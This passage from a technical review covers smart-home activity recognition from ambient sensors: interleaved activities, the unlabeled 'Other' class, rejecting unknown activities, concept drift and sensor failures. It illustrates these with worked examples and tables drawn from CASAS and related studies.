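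*Multiple-Goal Recognition from Low-Level Signals* (Chai and Yang, 2005) used a changing set of goal models, each of which moves through predefined states. It also allowed a single action to serve several goals, as when someone walks to the kitchen both to check the oven and to fetch a glass.

The simplest way to allow several labels is to use a separate yes-or-no classifier for each activity, as the PlaceLab study did with decision trees. Ten activities then need ten outputs, whereas giving every combination its own class would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, most with few or no examples. However, separate classifiers ignore which activities go together, so they could label somebody as showering and cooking at the same time. A graph like the one in CIGAR can correct such errors.

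Assigning several labels to a window is useful only if the annotator recorded which activities overlapped. Ross and Kelleher (2013), in *Accuracy and Timeliness in ML Based Activity Recognition*, annotated overlapping activities in recordings of pairs of people moving objects around a virtual building. They marked only the start and end of each activity, so activities could overlap. Many smart-home datasets instead give each event one label, so a recognizer that correctly reports two activities will be marked wrong on at least one of them.

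### Eight tasks in one apartment

In 2009, Singla, Cook and Schmitter-Edgecombe published an early test of interleaving with ambient sensors. Volunteers did eight household tasks in the CASAS apartment at Washington State University: filling a medication dispenser, watching a DVD, watering plants, answering the phone, writing a birthday card, making soup, cleaning and choosing an outfit for a friend. According to Washington State University's *CASAS Smart Home dataset* (2025), each volunteer first did the tasks separately, then did all eight again in any order, switching between them or combining them at will. An experimenter caused some of the interruptions by making the phone ring and asking questions about the DVD.

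*Systems and Methods for Adaptive Smart Environment Automation*, a patent application by Cook and Rashidi (2013), gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment, with 20 volunteers. Naive Bayes was 66.08 percent accurate and a hidden Markov model was 71.01 percent accurate. Ross and Kelleher also attribute an accuracy of about 66 percent for naive Bayes to the 2009 study. For comparison, a program that labeled every event "cleaning" would be right about a quarter of the time, because cleaning produced 118 of the roughly 496 events in an average set of eight tasks.

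Across all eight tasks, the hidden Markov model worked best with a window of 57 events. Four of the tasks produced fewer events than that on average, and the phone call produced only 31. A 57-event window was therefore too long to contain only one of these shorter tasks, even when the task was done without interruption.

Cook and Rashidi give no comparable accuracy for the uninterrupted tasks, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 29 percent of errors were due to interleaving. The sensors may also be responsible. Eight of them detected the use of particular items, including oatmeal, raisins, brown sugar and a phone book, but only the one under the medicine container clearly matches one of the eight tasks. For watering plants or writing a card, the models had to rely mostly on motion sensors. The annotators also labeled each event with only one activity, so the scores don't measure whether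 the models recognized tasks done in parallel.

A second experiment in the patent application suggests that interleaving may not be the main difficulty. Cook and Rashidi used a program that searches unlabeled data for recurring patterns, even those interrupted by unrelated events, and groups similar patterns into clusters. It can find the pattern *a b c* in *a b g e q y d c*, so an interruption doesn't necessarily hide a task. For 22 volunteers who interleaved the eight tasks, the program found clusters matching the tasks in 87.5 percent of the recordings, compared with 76 percent for 24 students who did five other tasks one after another.

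Cook and Rashidi call this surprising. It is probably due to where the tasks took place. Three of the five uninterrupted tasks (washing hands at the kitchen sink, cooking oatmeal and cleaning up afterwards) trigger many of the same sensors. In the eight interleaved tasks, people went to the television, the plants and the clothes closet. Tasks that share a location may therefore be harder to separate than tasks that alternate between locations, though a fair comparison would need the same tasks in both runs.

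Ross and Kelleher criticize the 2009 study for using one hidden Markov model with a single state per activity, because that model discards the order of steps within each task. In their reanalysis, they trained a separate four-state model for each activity. They also gave other classifiers a history of recent events, recorded either as whether each event had occurred or as how many times it had. Across their three datasets, support vector machines performed well, and the yes-or-no history regularly did better than the counts. This may be because a count depends on how long somebody stays at a task before switching, while a yes-or-no feature changes much less.

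### Cutting the stream where the activity changes

A program could avoid windows that straddle a switch between activities by detecting the switch first and cutting there. Aminikhanghahi and Cook do this with change-point detection. Their program compares two consecutive groups of sensor events on features such as the time of day, the most frequent sensor and the number of times each sensor fired, and it counts a large enough difference as a transition. This step needs no activity labels because the program only has to detect a change, not identify the activity.

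They compared four ways of using the result:

| Method | Use of transitions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sliding window | None |
| Window with an extra feature | Adds information about the latest transition to each window |
| Majority label | Classifies windows, then gives everything between two transitions the commonest label |
| Whole segment | Classifies everything between two transitions as one activity |

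The approach raised average accuracy by "more than 1%" on data from 29 homes, recorded for up to 18 months each, which is far more data than most studies in this field use. That is a small gain for a method that addresses one of the main differences between test data and live data. Missed transitions may partly explain why the gain is small, because the whole-segment method then gives two activities the same label. False transitions reduce accuracy less, but they split an activity into pieces.

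Better segmentation would not solve interleaving either. Even perfect segmentation would split the tea example into three segments without connecting the last to the first. Concurrent activities don't fit this scheme, since Aminikhanghahi and Cook define segments as non-overlapping. If somebody turns on the television halfway through dinner, the program may detect a change even though dinner hasn't ended.

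Detection is also delayed, because a program that compares events before and after 08:11:30 to decide whether it was a transition has to wait for the later events. In *LastAct*, Liu and colleagues argue that this wait makes many change-point methods hard to use live. A short wait does no harm for some purposes. Aminikhanghahi and Cook mention reminders for people with memory problems, which are less disruptive between activities than during one.

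### Following the resident's path through the home

MARAuder's Map and LastAct, two recent systems from a group at the University of Georgia, were designed for sensor streams that haven't already been divided by activity. Both take sensor events, their times and a floor plan showing the sensor locations. They draw the events onto the plan as a sequence of images, so that a walk from the kettle to the phone in the hall appears as a line across the map. A neural network then detects patterns in these paths. If the network were given only sensor names, it would first have to learn which sensors are close together.

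A resident's path doesn't always identify the activity. In Milan, taking morning medication, taking evening medication and general kitchen activity all trigger sensors in the same part of the kitchen. MARAuder's Map therefore also uses the hour and the day of the week. Morning medication usually starts between 7 and 10 a.m. and evening medication after 7 p.m., while kitchen activity is spread over the day. The system also learns to give more weight to the most informative parts of each window, which helps when a window contains several activities. Liu and colleagues report that it outperformed strong baselines on several real-home datasets.

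LastAct is designed to identify only the activity under way at the last event in a window, even if that activity accounts for only a few of the window's events. Earlier researchers tried to reduce the influence of outdated events by giving older events less weight. Liu and colleagues argue that age is a poor guide, because an old event may belong to the current activity and a recent one to the activity before it. LastAct instead estimates when the latest activity began, suppresses the events before that point, and keeps later events at full strength. Its large gains came on mixed windows.

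Suppressing events from before the latest transition works well when somebody finishes one task and starts another, but less well when they return to an earlier task. In the 30-event tea window, 18 events belong to making tea, so the window's purity is 60 percent. The latest transition is the end of the call, so if LastAct finds it correctly, it suppresses the first 10 tea events along with the call and has only 8 events left. The interleaved hidden Markov model would have summarized those 10 events in its bookmark. LastAct as described cannot restore them, although a system could in principle combine the two ideas.

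Neither paper lists recognition in an unseen home among its contributions, so their results aren't comparable with the 49 percent that DeepCASAS averaged across homes. The floor plan would show where a new home's sensors are, which arbitrary sensor names do not. But a network trained to associate cooking with the upper left of the map may do badly in a home whose kitchen is at the lower right.

### Whose habits does the model learn?

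How people switch between tasks depends on the person as well as the home. One resident waits beside the kettle, while another waters the plants until it boils. Somebody with a mobile phone can keep cooking during a call, but somebody whose phone is in the hall has to leave the kitchen. A person with memory problems may leave the stove and not return. A model that has learned one resident's transitions could mislabel another's, even in an identical apartment.

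Cook and Rashidi provide some direct evidence that people differ in how they interleave activities. Their 22 volunteers did the same eight tasks in the same apartment, with the same instruction to be efficient, but interwove the tasks differently, so the layout can't explain the differences. The observation doesn't show how much accuracy a recognizer loses when it is used on someone whose habits differ from those in its training data, and a single session of assigned tasks may not resemble what people do at home.

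The interleaved hidden Markov model might not have to be relearned entirely in a new home. Its table of switches between 11 activities has 11 × 11 = 121 entries, while its tables for the order of objects within activities have 11 × 43 × 43 = 20,339. The switching table is small enough to fill with neutral values or estimate from a few days of observations. In the stir-fry simulation, the improvement came from storing which activity had used the spoon, not from knowing how often the cook stopped to drink. Most residents probably do often resume a task where they left it, although the order of their steps may differ.

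Modayil and colleagues also found that the model needed little labeled data. Its error rate was 3.7 percent after one day of training, lower than the ordinary model's 4.5 percent after nine days. Retraining for each resident therefore looks feasible, provided the new home has equally informative sensors and someone labels a day of sensor data.

The public recordings from the eight-task experiment would allow a more direct test, because Washington State University provides a separate interleaved recording for each of 19 participants. A researcher could train a recognizer on 18 people and test it on the 19th, first with the switching probabilities of the other 18 and then with that person's own, estimated from a separate part of the session. Since the apartment and its sensors would be the same in both tests, the difference in accuracy would measure the effect of using other people's switching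 habits.

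## Unlabeled time and activities the recognizer never learned

Annotators leave much of a resident's day unlabeled. In the example of the interrupted tea, the walk from the kettle to the phone is part of neither making tea nor taking the call. Benchmark datasets put all such events in the "Other" class, which is larger than any named activity in both Aruba and Milan.

### What ends up in "Other"

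Part of the "Other" class is movement between activities. In the Milan log, the resident stopped reading at 08:35:13 and started in the kitchen at 08:35:26. The three events in between come from the walk, so they count as "Other".

The class also includes everything the annotators had no label for, which could be ironing, playing the piano or looking for a lost key. *Activity Learning as a Foundation for Security Monitoring in Smart Homes* describes it as a potentially boundless combination of activities.

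Gaps in the annotation can also add ordinary activity to "Other". The original Milan log has no start mark for the kitchen activity, so a program that read the marks literally could count those ten minutes in the kitchen as "Other". A recognizer trained on the result would learn that ordinary kitchen events are sometimes "Other".

Thukral and colleagues found that "Other" accounts for about half of the data points in Aruba and 46 percent (1,943 of 4,253) in Milan. In *Integrating Temporal Context into Streaming Data for Human Activity Recognition*, Vicini, Rudorfer and colleagues (2026) report similar shares, 46.4 to 49.5 percent of events, for Aruba and three apartments (TM006, TM007 and TM008) whose residents installed a CASAS sensor kit themselves.

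These figures are shares of the data, not of time. Someone asleep triggers few motion events in eight hours, while someone walking through the home triggers many in a minute, so "Other" probably accounts for less than half of the resident's time.

### Deleting the class

The simplest treatment is to delete "Other" from the training data, but then every "Other" data point gets a wrong label in use. In Aruba, a recognizer that names 95 percent of the remaining 6,477 data points correctly would be right on

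0.95 × 6,477 ≈ 6,153

of 12,831 data points, or 48 percent. The same calculation gives 52 percent for Milan. A better classifier would hardly help. Even if it never confused two named activities, its accuracy in Aruba would be only 50.5 percent.

### Training it as a class

If the training data include "Other" as an activity, the recognizer can at least output that label. The effect depends on which events the researchers score.

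Much of the work on live streams builds on *Activity Recognition on Streaming Sensor Data* (Krishnan and Cook, 2012), which studied how to label a stream as it arrives. One of its methods gives less weight to sensors that rarely fire together with the last sensor in the window, so if a window ends at the fridge, earlier events from the bedroom count for little. Krishnan and Cook also gave the classifier the previous activity, and combining the two methods worked best in their experiments. When "Other" is one of the labels, the previous activity will often be "Other", which gives little indication of what comes next.

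Vicini and colleagues reran several of these methods under fairly realistic conditions. Their windows end at each new event, whether or not an activity has just begun, and the test data were recorded later than the training data. The classifier gives each window the label that is most common among the training windows most similar to it. They scored it first on all events, then without the "Other" class. The table gives accuracy in percent for plain sensor counts and for the weighted version.

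| Home | Counts, all events | Counts, "Other" excluded | Weighted, all events | Weighted, "Other" excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TM006 | 53.7 | 25.1 | 57.7 | 33.7 |
| TM007 | 57.0 | 33.1 | 60.4 | 51.6 |
| TM008 | 50.2 | 26.1 | 61.8 | 52.5 |
| Aruba | 77.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 |

In the three self-installed homes, the classifier using plain counts correctly identifies only a quarter to a third of the named activities. Its overall scores are around 50 percent or higher because it does much better on "Other". Vicini and colleagues found that it regularly confused every activity with "Other".

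Scoring all events together can also hide progress on named activities. In TM007, weighting the events raises accuracy on those activities by 18.5 points but overall accuracy by only 3.4, so the classifier must have become worse at recognizing "Other".

Leaving "Other" out of the scoring hides false alarms. With plain counts in Aruba, excluding it lowers accuracy from 77.4 to 69.6 percent but raises weighted F1 from 76.3 to 78.5. F1 probably rises because an "Other" event mislabeled as cooking, for example, no longer lowers the precision for cooking.

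One compromise keeps "Other" as a class but leaves it out when calculating the weights, so that random walks through the home don't affect the weights. This changed accuracy on named activities by −1.4 to +1.7 points in three homes, compared with the ordinary weights. For TM008, the published scores with and without "Other" are identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.

All of these tests took place within one home.

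### Different leftovers in different homes

Cooking in two homes has something in common, such as food and a stove. "Other" has no such core, because it consists of whatever remains after the annotators have applied their list. If *k* stands for each unlisted behavior, the readings in the class follow

p(x | Other) = Σₖ wₖ p(x | k),

where wₖ is that behavior's share of the class. A new home can change the behaviors, their shares and the readings they produce, all at once.

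In the transfer from Cairo to Kyoto7, for example, at least 172 of Cairo's 748 "Other" data points had names in the original annotation, 105 for waking up and 67 for "Night Wandering". Thukral and colleagues moved both into "Other" to get a common list of activities. A dementia service would want to know about night wandering, but no recognizer trained on the relabeled data could report it.

The Cairo training data have only 30 examples of going from bed to the toilet. They have 3.5 times as many examples of waking up, which triggers much the same sensors and is labeled "Other". A network trained on Cairo is therefore likely to label many of Kyoto7's 73 data points for going from bed to the toilet as "Other". It may also fail to recognize Kyoto7's own "Other" activities. Studying, for instance, probably resembles "Work" more than it resembles anything in Cairo's "Other" class.

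In Thukral and colleagues' main comparison, their sentence-based method reached at most 47.3 percent accuracy on this transfer, below DeepCASAS's 53.8 percent. Encoding the sentences with a different language model later raised its accuracy on every pair of homes. The researchers attribute the poor first result to scarce, unbalanced training data, different sensors, and the mismatch in "Other", so it isn't clear how much the mismatch contributed. Retraining the network with waking up as its own class in Cairo would help show this.

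### Finding patterns among the leftovers

Some of what annotators call "Other" recurs every day, and a program can look for it without labels, which is called activity discovery. Cook, Krishnan and Rashidi (2012) used this method in *Activity Discovery and Activity Recognition* to divide the data outside the predefined classes into new classes that a recognizer could learn.

As Bouchabou and colleagues describe Cook's method, the program looks for the sequence of events that best compresses the recording. In a simplified version, it replaces each occurrence of a pattern with a single symbol and stores the pattern once. A pattern of *L* events that occurs *n* times then saves

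n(L − 1) − L

entries. If a resident walks to the window, opens it and returns to the armchair, and this produces the same six events on 20 days, the saving is 20 × 5 − 6 = 94. A six-event sequence that occurs only once costs one entry more than it saves, so the program ignores it. After many rounds, it groups similar patterns into clusters and passes them to a classifier.

Each cluster is more uniform than "Other" and therefore easier to learn. Cook and colleagues report that, in tests with CASAS data, discovery can improve recognition as well as reveal patterns of behavior.

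*Discovering Human Activities from Binary Data in Smart Homes* uses clustering in two stages, first to find frequent sequences within each day and then to find those that recur across days. The method was designed for motion sensors and tested on seven months of recordings from one apartment and three months from another. *DISCOVER* (2025) also looks for smaller units of activity in unlabeled, unsegmented home data.

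Discovery suits a new home because it needs no labels and can start from the resident's own data. But the clusters it finds have no names, so somebody has to look at the events and decide that they mean "airs the living room", although a language model may be able to suggest this. Discovery is also of little use for rare activities. Using a new medical device twice does not yet produce a pattern worth compressing, and falls may never happen often enough to produce one.

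### Rejecting what the recognizer doesn't know

An open-set recognizer learns only the named activities but must also detect when an input belongs to none of them. *From Offline to Real-Time Distributed Activity Recognition in Wireless Sensor Networks* distinguishes a closed universe, where all activities are defined at the start, from an open one, where the system can discover new activities as it runs. A closed universe is hard to defend when a system monitors a home for years. *Discovery and recognition of unknown activities* argues that residents can't be expected to keep to a predefined list.

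The easiest way to detect unknown activities is with a confidence threshold. The recognizer outputs "unknown" whenever its highest probability is below, say, 0.8. This works poorly if the probabilities come from a softmax, the usual last step of a neural network, which turns a raw score *s* for each activity into

p(y | x) = exp(s_y) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Suppose a recognizer scores cooking, eating and sleeping at 4, 1 and −2, which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.95 for cooking. The resident then repots plants at the kitchen counter, which resembles all three activities less, and each score falls by 3, to 1, −2 and −5. Cooking still gets 0.95. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so weak evidence for all three activities can produce the same confidence as strong evidence for one.

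A distance threshold keeps some of the lost information. If h(x) is the network's internal vector for a window and μ_y is the average vector for activity *y* in training, the recognizer calculates

d(x) = min over y of ‖h(x) − μ_y‖

and rejects the window if this distance is too large. Repotting plants may be closer to cooking than to anything else and still be too far away to count as cooking.

Both methods need a threshold. With a stricter one, the recognizer mislabels fewer unknown activities as known ones but also rejects more of the activities it was trained on. The next table applies invented rejection rates to the Aruba counts, treating all "Other" data points as unknown. It assumes the recognizer labels 95 percent of the accepted known activities correctly.

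| Threshold | Unknowns rejected | Known activities rejected | Data points handled correctly | Correct among the labels given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 48% | 48% |
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 72% | 63% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 83% | 78% |
| Strict | 95% | 40% | 76% | 88% |

The medium threshold handles the most data points correctly, but it isn't best for every purpose. The strict threshold might better suit a service that phones a relative about each unusual event, because fewer of its labels are wrong, but it would cause a service that adds up cooking time to miss two-fifths of that time.

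Researchers often summarize such a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which here is the probability that the detector rates a random unknown window as less familiar than a random known one. Joining the table's settings with straight lines gives an area of about 0.90. Despite this high area, the detector has to reject 40 percent of known activities to catch 95 percent of unknown ones. A second measure is the share of unknown windows the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of known windows. Researchers can also treat "unknown" as an extra class and compute a single F1 score that covers both detecting unknown activities and naming known ones.

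Researchers can test how a recognizer handles unknown activities by leaving one labeled activity out of training and including it in the test. The correct labels are then known, but the test is easier than real use if the omitted activity is long and distinctive. For a recognizer trained only on kitchen activities, sleeping would be easy to detect as new, but a seven-second walk down the hall would be harder.

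Recent open-set work on activity recognition seems to rely mainly on worn devices. In *Hi-OSCAR*, McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025) arrange activities in a tree and place each unknown activity at the nearest branch. They report that their classifier rejects unknown activities while matching the best existing methods on known ones. They also collected, apparently using body-worn sensors, a dataset of nineteen activities that include everyday tasks, commuting and rapid movements. A similar tree could be useful in a home, since a carer learns more from "an unlisted kitchen activity" than from "unknown". Comparable tests with ambient sensors from 2024 to 2026 are hard to find, though some may exist.

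Rejected windows could also be used to learn new activities. *More Reliable Neighborhood Contrastive Learning for Novel Class Discovery* defines novel class discovery as using labeled known activities to sort unlabeled new ones into classes, and requires that the unlabeled data contain no known activities. At the strict setting in the table, however, 30 percent of the rejected data points would be known activities, so a cluster that appears new could actually be a known activity such as cooking or sleeping.

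### A new activity or a new home?

In an unfamiliar home, a detector has to tell unknown activities from known ones that look different there. Cooking in a different kitchen can be as far from the training examples as an activity the recognizer was never trained on. A threshold that rejects 10 percent of known activities in Aruba might therefore reject most of them in Milan. The recognizer would then give fewer wrong labels but also few useful ones. Loosening the threshold enough to accept Milan's cooking would also admit more unknown activities.

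Distance alone can't separate the two, because it measures only how unusual a window is. The pattern of rejections over several weeks may help. If the detector rejects nearly everything from the first day on, the home is probably the cause. A new group of rejections after months of normal operation suggests that the resident's life has changed or that a sensor has moved.

Some new activities produce no unusual sensor data. Suppose a resident who used to read on the couch takes up crochet there, at the same time of day. The couch sensor sends the same events as before, so the recognizer will still label the activity "reading" at any threshold that accepts real reading.

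## How routines, seasons and failing sensors change the data over time

Sensor events can stop matching the training data even in the home where a recognizer was trained, for example when the resident falls ill, winter comes, somebody moves the sofa or a battery runs down. Researchers call this *concept drift*. Bouchabou and colleagues describe one form of it, in which residents' habits gradually move away from those in the training data. Ye and colleagues note in their review that many researchers simplify the problem by assuming that the data distribution stays the same over time.

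### Changes in the resident's life

*Design and Evaluation of a Solo-Resident Smart Home Testbed* distinguishes sudden changes, which follow a specific health event, from gradual ones, which accompany a worsening condition. A hospital stay can empty the home for two weeks. After one partner dies, a recognizer trained on a couple receives only the other's sensor events. During a pandemic lockdown, a resident who used to be out all day may work at the kitchen table, so motion there at eleven in the morning no longer suggests cooking. A resident with worsening arthritis may take slightly longer over meals each month, so there is no particular day when the old model stops fitting.

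No published study appears to have measured how much accuracy a recognizer loses through any of these events. Changes in routine are easier to measure. *Unobtrusive Monitoring the Daily Activity Routine of Elderly People Living Alone* describes a method in which each triggered sensor releases a virtual scent that spreads and evaporates, so a map of the scent shows where the resident has been and how recently. When applied to data from van Kasteren's House C, with 24–30 November 2008 as the reference week, the method flagged 21 and 22 November and 5 and 6 December as unusual. The annotations confirm that the resident slept, ate or went out at unusual times on those days.

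All four days were Fridays or Saturdays. A reference averaged over a whole week mostly describes weekdays, so the method may have detected the resident's weekends rather than a lasting change. For a recognizer trained only on data from Monday to Thursday, this kind of "drift" would recur every week.

*Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates residents' preferences from their behavior and compares them between two dates and between people. Its hypothesis is that a resident's behavior changes less over time than it differs from other residents' behavior. If this is correct, changes in a resident's habits should reduce a recognizer's accuracy less than a move to another household would. The hypothesis covers only behavior, however, and the sensors also change over time.

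### Seasons and furniture

Seasons change both the resident's behavior and the sensor readings. In summer a resident may eat later and spend evenings in the garden, where no sensor fires. Window contacts can stay open for days, light sensors respond to longer daylight, and a warm kitchen no longer means the stove is on. In the Cairo home, where the only sensors besides motion detectors measure temperature, a recognizer that had learned to associate warmth with cooking could no longer rely on temperature to detect it in a heat wave.

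Most of the benchmark recordings are too short to show how routines, seasons and failing sensors change the data. A recognizer trained on a few weeks or months of data lacks examples from some seasons, and a test on the same recording can't show how well it works in those seasons.

Moving furniture changes which activity a sensor's signal indicates. If the resident moves the couch to the opposite wall, the sensor above its old position now detects people walking past, and relaxing triggers a different sensor. This affects the recognizer like a small change in floor plan. Tests of LastAct with a shifted map showed that even slight errors in sensor positions can matter.

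### How often sensors fail

Some of the most detailed failure records come from Hnat, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Successful Residential Sensing Deployments*. They installed more than 1,200 sensors in over 20 homes and analyzed the failures in four of them over seven months. They measured losses in sensor-days, the length of an outage in days multiplied by the number of sensors it affected. These are the totals for the four homes:

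| Cause | Sensor-days lost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A whole group of sensors, for example because its radio receiver or software failed | 9,780 | 53% |
| The computer that collects the home's data | 5,735 | 31% |
| Unplugged sensor | 1,023 | 6% |
| Dead battery | 637 | 3% |
| Internet connection | 535 | 3% |
| Radio link to one sensor | 533 | 3% |
| Power cut | 110 | 1% |

Most of the lost time here came from faults that silenced many sensors together, and a single hard-drive failure accounted for 5,590 sensor-days. Dead batteries were a minor cause. Losing many sensors at once affects a recognizer very differently from losing one. If all the motion detectors stop together, the home looks as if the resident is asleep or out.

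Losses also depended on maintenance. Group failures increased in all four homes after the paper's submission deadline on 8 April, when the researchers stopped watching the alerts as closely. Repairs usually took days in the researchers' own homes but sometimes took several weeks in volunteers' homes.

Ye (2016) cites Hnat and colleagues for an average of one sensor failure per day and considers sensor faults an obstacle to widespread use. That rate comes from a period when Hnat and colleagues had more than 500 sensors running in about six houses. If each sensor lasts a year on average, 500 sensors produce about 1.4 failures a day, and a home with 30 sensors has one about every 12 days. That is still too often for a service that has to send a technician each time.

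Many sensor failures had ordinary causes. Residents unplugged sensors to plug in a hairdryer or laptop, a robot vacuum cleaner repeatedly pulled out plugs, and guests and cleaners knocked sensors out of place.

The downtime figures count only silence. Motion and contact sensors send nothing when nobody triggers them, so Hnat and colleagues treated them as down only after 36 hours without an event. Shorter outages don't appear in the totals, and neither do sensors that kept sending misleading events. For a recognizer, these other faults can be just as harmful:

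| Fault in a kitchen motion sensor | Events received | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or unplugged | None | The resident seems never to cook |
| Weak battery or poor radio link | Some are missing | Meals seem shorter or less frequent |
| Stuck | The same reading, or constant repeats | Somebody seems to be in the kitchen all day |
| Knocked askew | Events from the hallway | Walking past looks like cooking |
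| Blocked by a new shelf | Events from part of the room | Cooking is detected only near the door |

### Recognizing activities with sensors missing

Most activities trigger several sensors, so a recognizer can often identify an activity without one of them. The system in *Idea* (Kodeswaran, Kokku and colleagues, 2016) relies on this redundancy. During training, it finds sets of sensors that often fire in the same activity and turns each set into a rule. In van Kasteren's House A, preparing dinner triggers six sensors and yields 18 rules, so Idea can recognize it without the grocery cupboard's sensor. Leaving the house has only one rule, which uses only the front-door sensor, so Idea can't detect any departure if that sensor fails.

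Kodeswaran and colleagues simulated failures by deleting sensors' events from eight public recordings. With one, three or seven sensors missing, the Idea system lost less accuracy than naive Bayes or a hidden Markov model. It also lost less in the Aruba home than in House B, because Aruba's sensors overlap more.

Part of this robustness probably comes from Idea's reliance on time. Idea gives an activity's usual hour and duration 1,000 times the weight of its sensor evidence, so losing a sensor often makes little difference. That weighting should also make Idea more vulnerable to changes in routine. In House A, dinner preparation peaks at about 8 p.m. and breakfast preparation at 11 a.m., and the two use similar sensors, so Idea tells them apart mainly by time. If a resident started cooking dinner in the early afternoon, Idea could confuse the two. The tests did not cover such a change because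 Kodeswaran and colleagues assume for simplicity that habits stay the same after training.

### Accuracy month by month

Training a recognizer once and scoring it every month without updating it would measure the combined effect of these changes, but no study of ambient sensors seems to have done this. The nearest equivalent is a study of identifying household devices from their network traffic. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) trained a classifier and scored it weekly for the next two years. Performance got worse overall, though recognition of some devices later recovered. A device's traffic could also change without causing errors, as long as it stayed on the right side of the boundaries the classifier had learned.

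Activity recognizers might show a similar pattern, for example if accuracy recovers when a season returns. A single test after six months could then misrepresent the trend. Existing recordings are long enough for a better test. The Aruba recording covers 219 days, and some of those that Aminikhanghahi and Cook used are much longer. A researcher could train a recognizer on the first month and test it on each later month separately, provided the annotators labelled the whole recording consistently.

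Hiremath and Plötz (2023), in *The Lifespan of Human Activity Recognition Systems for Smart Homes*, argue that a recognizer needs continual improvement after installation, which usually means updating it with new labels. To time these updates, the system first has to detect that something has changed.

### A drift detector, step by step

A program can test for changes in the data without knowing whether accuracy has fallen. One such method, PCAR (Permutation-based Change Detection in Activity Routine), was designed for long smart-home recordings. *Analyzing Sensor-Based Time Series Data to Track Changes in Physical Activity* adapts it to shorter periods and applies it to patients in rehabilitation. The example below uses invented numbers and a simple distance measure to show how such a detector works.

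The program first averages the days within a reference period and within a recent one. If it does this for every hour, the result is an activity curve, which *Ageing Safely in the Digital Era* defines as the share of time a person spends on each activity in each part of the day. For the hour from 6 to 7 p.m., two separate weeks might look like this:

| Activity | Reference week | Recent week |
|---|---|---|
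| Cooking | 50% | 20% |
| Eating | 20% | 20% |
| Relaxing | 30% | 60% |

Next it computes a distance between the two weeks. If p(a) and q(a) are the shares for activity *a*, one option is

D = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)| = ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3,

so 30 percent of the hour has moved from one activity to another.

The program then checks whether chance could explain that distance. It pools all 14 days and splits them into two groups of seven in each of the 3,432 possible ways. If only four of these splits give a distance of 0.3 or more, the probability of getting a distance that large by chance is 4/3,432 ≈ 0.0012.

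Finally, it repeats the test for the other 23 hours. With the usual threshold of 0.05, 24 tests would produce 1.2 false alarms on average in a home where nothing had changed. One correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/24 ≈ 0.0021. The change at dinnertime remains significant at this threshold.

This correction limits how quickly the detector can respond. With six days in each period, the twelve days can be divided into two equal groups in 924 ways. Swapping the two groups gives the same distance, so the lowest possible probability is 2/924 ≈ 0.0022. This is too high to pass the test, so the detector could not flag even a complete change of routine until the seventh day.

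The shuffling also assumes that each day was equally likely to fall in either period. Illness breaks this assumption because sick days tend to follow one another, so a week in bed can look like a significant change in lifestyle. Comparing whole weeks at least balances the weekends, unlike the House C example, which compared single days with an average.

*Analyzing Sensor-Based Time Series Data* recommends computing several change scores, because a change that more methods detect is better supported. But all the methods use the same data, so a dead sensor could raise every score. Agreement among the methods would then show only that the data had changed.

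### A weak battery or a lost appetite

Suppose the kitchen motion sensor used to send 40 events a day and now sends 20. The battery may be weak, or the resident may be eating less. The first needs a technician and the second perhaps a doctor. The motion sensor alone can't distinguish them, but other sensors may help:

| Explanation | Fridge door | Stove power |
|---|---|---|
| Weak battery in the motion sensor | Unchanged | Unchanged |
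| Resident eats less | Fewer openings | Less use |
| Resident has meals delivered | Fewer openings | Less use |

The fridge and stove can rule out a simple battery problem, but they can't show whether the resident is skipping meals or ordering them.

Idea detects a failed sensor by checking whether it fires during activities recognized from other sensors. In House A's training data, the fridge sensor does not fire in 40 percent of drinking episodes and 5 percent of cooking episodes. If Idea detects one episode of each but no fridge event, the probability that a working sensor would miss both is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. This is below an alarm threshold of 0.1, so Idea reports a fault. In House B, monitoring eating alone revealed a failed fridge sensor in 12 hours. Monitoring drinking took about 17 hours, even though the resident drank far more often, because drinking triggered the fridge sensor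 less reliably.

Idea might have misidentified the activity, so Kodeswaran and colleagues also multiply each probability by the accuracy with which it recognizes that activity, 0.93 for drinking and 0.89 for cooking. They say that this delays alarms, but multiplying by a number below 1 lowers the score and makes an alarm come sooner. A correction in the right direction would raise it. If the fridge always stays silent when Idea has misidentified the activity, the result is

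(0.93 × 0.4 + 0.07) × (0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11) ≈ 0.07.

This still triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.1, but not at 0.05.

A change in habits can also cause a false alarm. A resident who switches to canned food may cook without opening the fridge. Kodeswaran and colleagues assume that habits won't change for all activities at once, so fridge events during other activities will show that the sensor still works. That may hold when a resident tries a new recipe, but not when one comes home from the hospital weak and on a new diet. If the resident stops cooking and drinking altogether, Idea detects neither activity, so this test would not raise an alarm.

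A change in a home's sensor data can come from a failing sensor or from a change in the resident's routine, and researchers have interpreted such changes both ways. Monekosso (2013) updates a model with new observations, compares it with the earlier model and treats a difference as a sign of sensor failure. *Routine-Deviation Detection in Smart-Home Sensor Networks Using GRU Prediction* discusses research in which changes in routine can indicate a health problem.

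Automatically updating a baseline can hide a gradual change. Suppose a system compares each week's average daily number of kitchen events with a baseline, then sets the new baseline to 90 percent of the old one plus 10 percent of that week's average. The resident starts at 40 events a day, and the average falls by one each week. After 20 weeks it has halved to 20, but the baseline has also fallen, to about 28. The gap never reaches 10, so an alarm set to go off at 10 never does. With the baseline fixed at 40, it would have gone off in week 10.

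A fixed baseline may cause an alarm every summer. A sensible compromise would be to let the recognizer adapt so that its labels stay accurate, but keep the original baseline for the carer's reports. Idea periodically relearns its rules to account for changes in behavior. Unless somebody compares the old and new rules, the relearning could remove the evidence that a resident has stopped using the stove.

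### When a rule supplies the fault labels

Researchers need recordings with verified faults to test whether a program can recognize faults. These are scarce, so researchers may label the data with a rule instead. *A Reproducible Benchmark-Validity Audit and Calibration Study for Cross-Home Fault Diagnosis* (Saydirasulov, Buriboev and colleagues, 2026) examines what a high score on such labels means.

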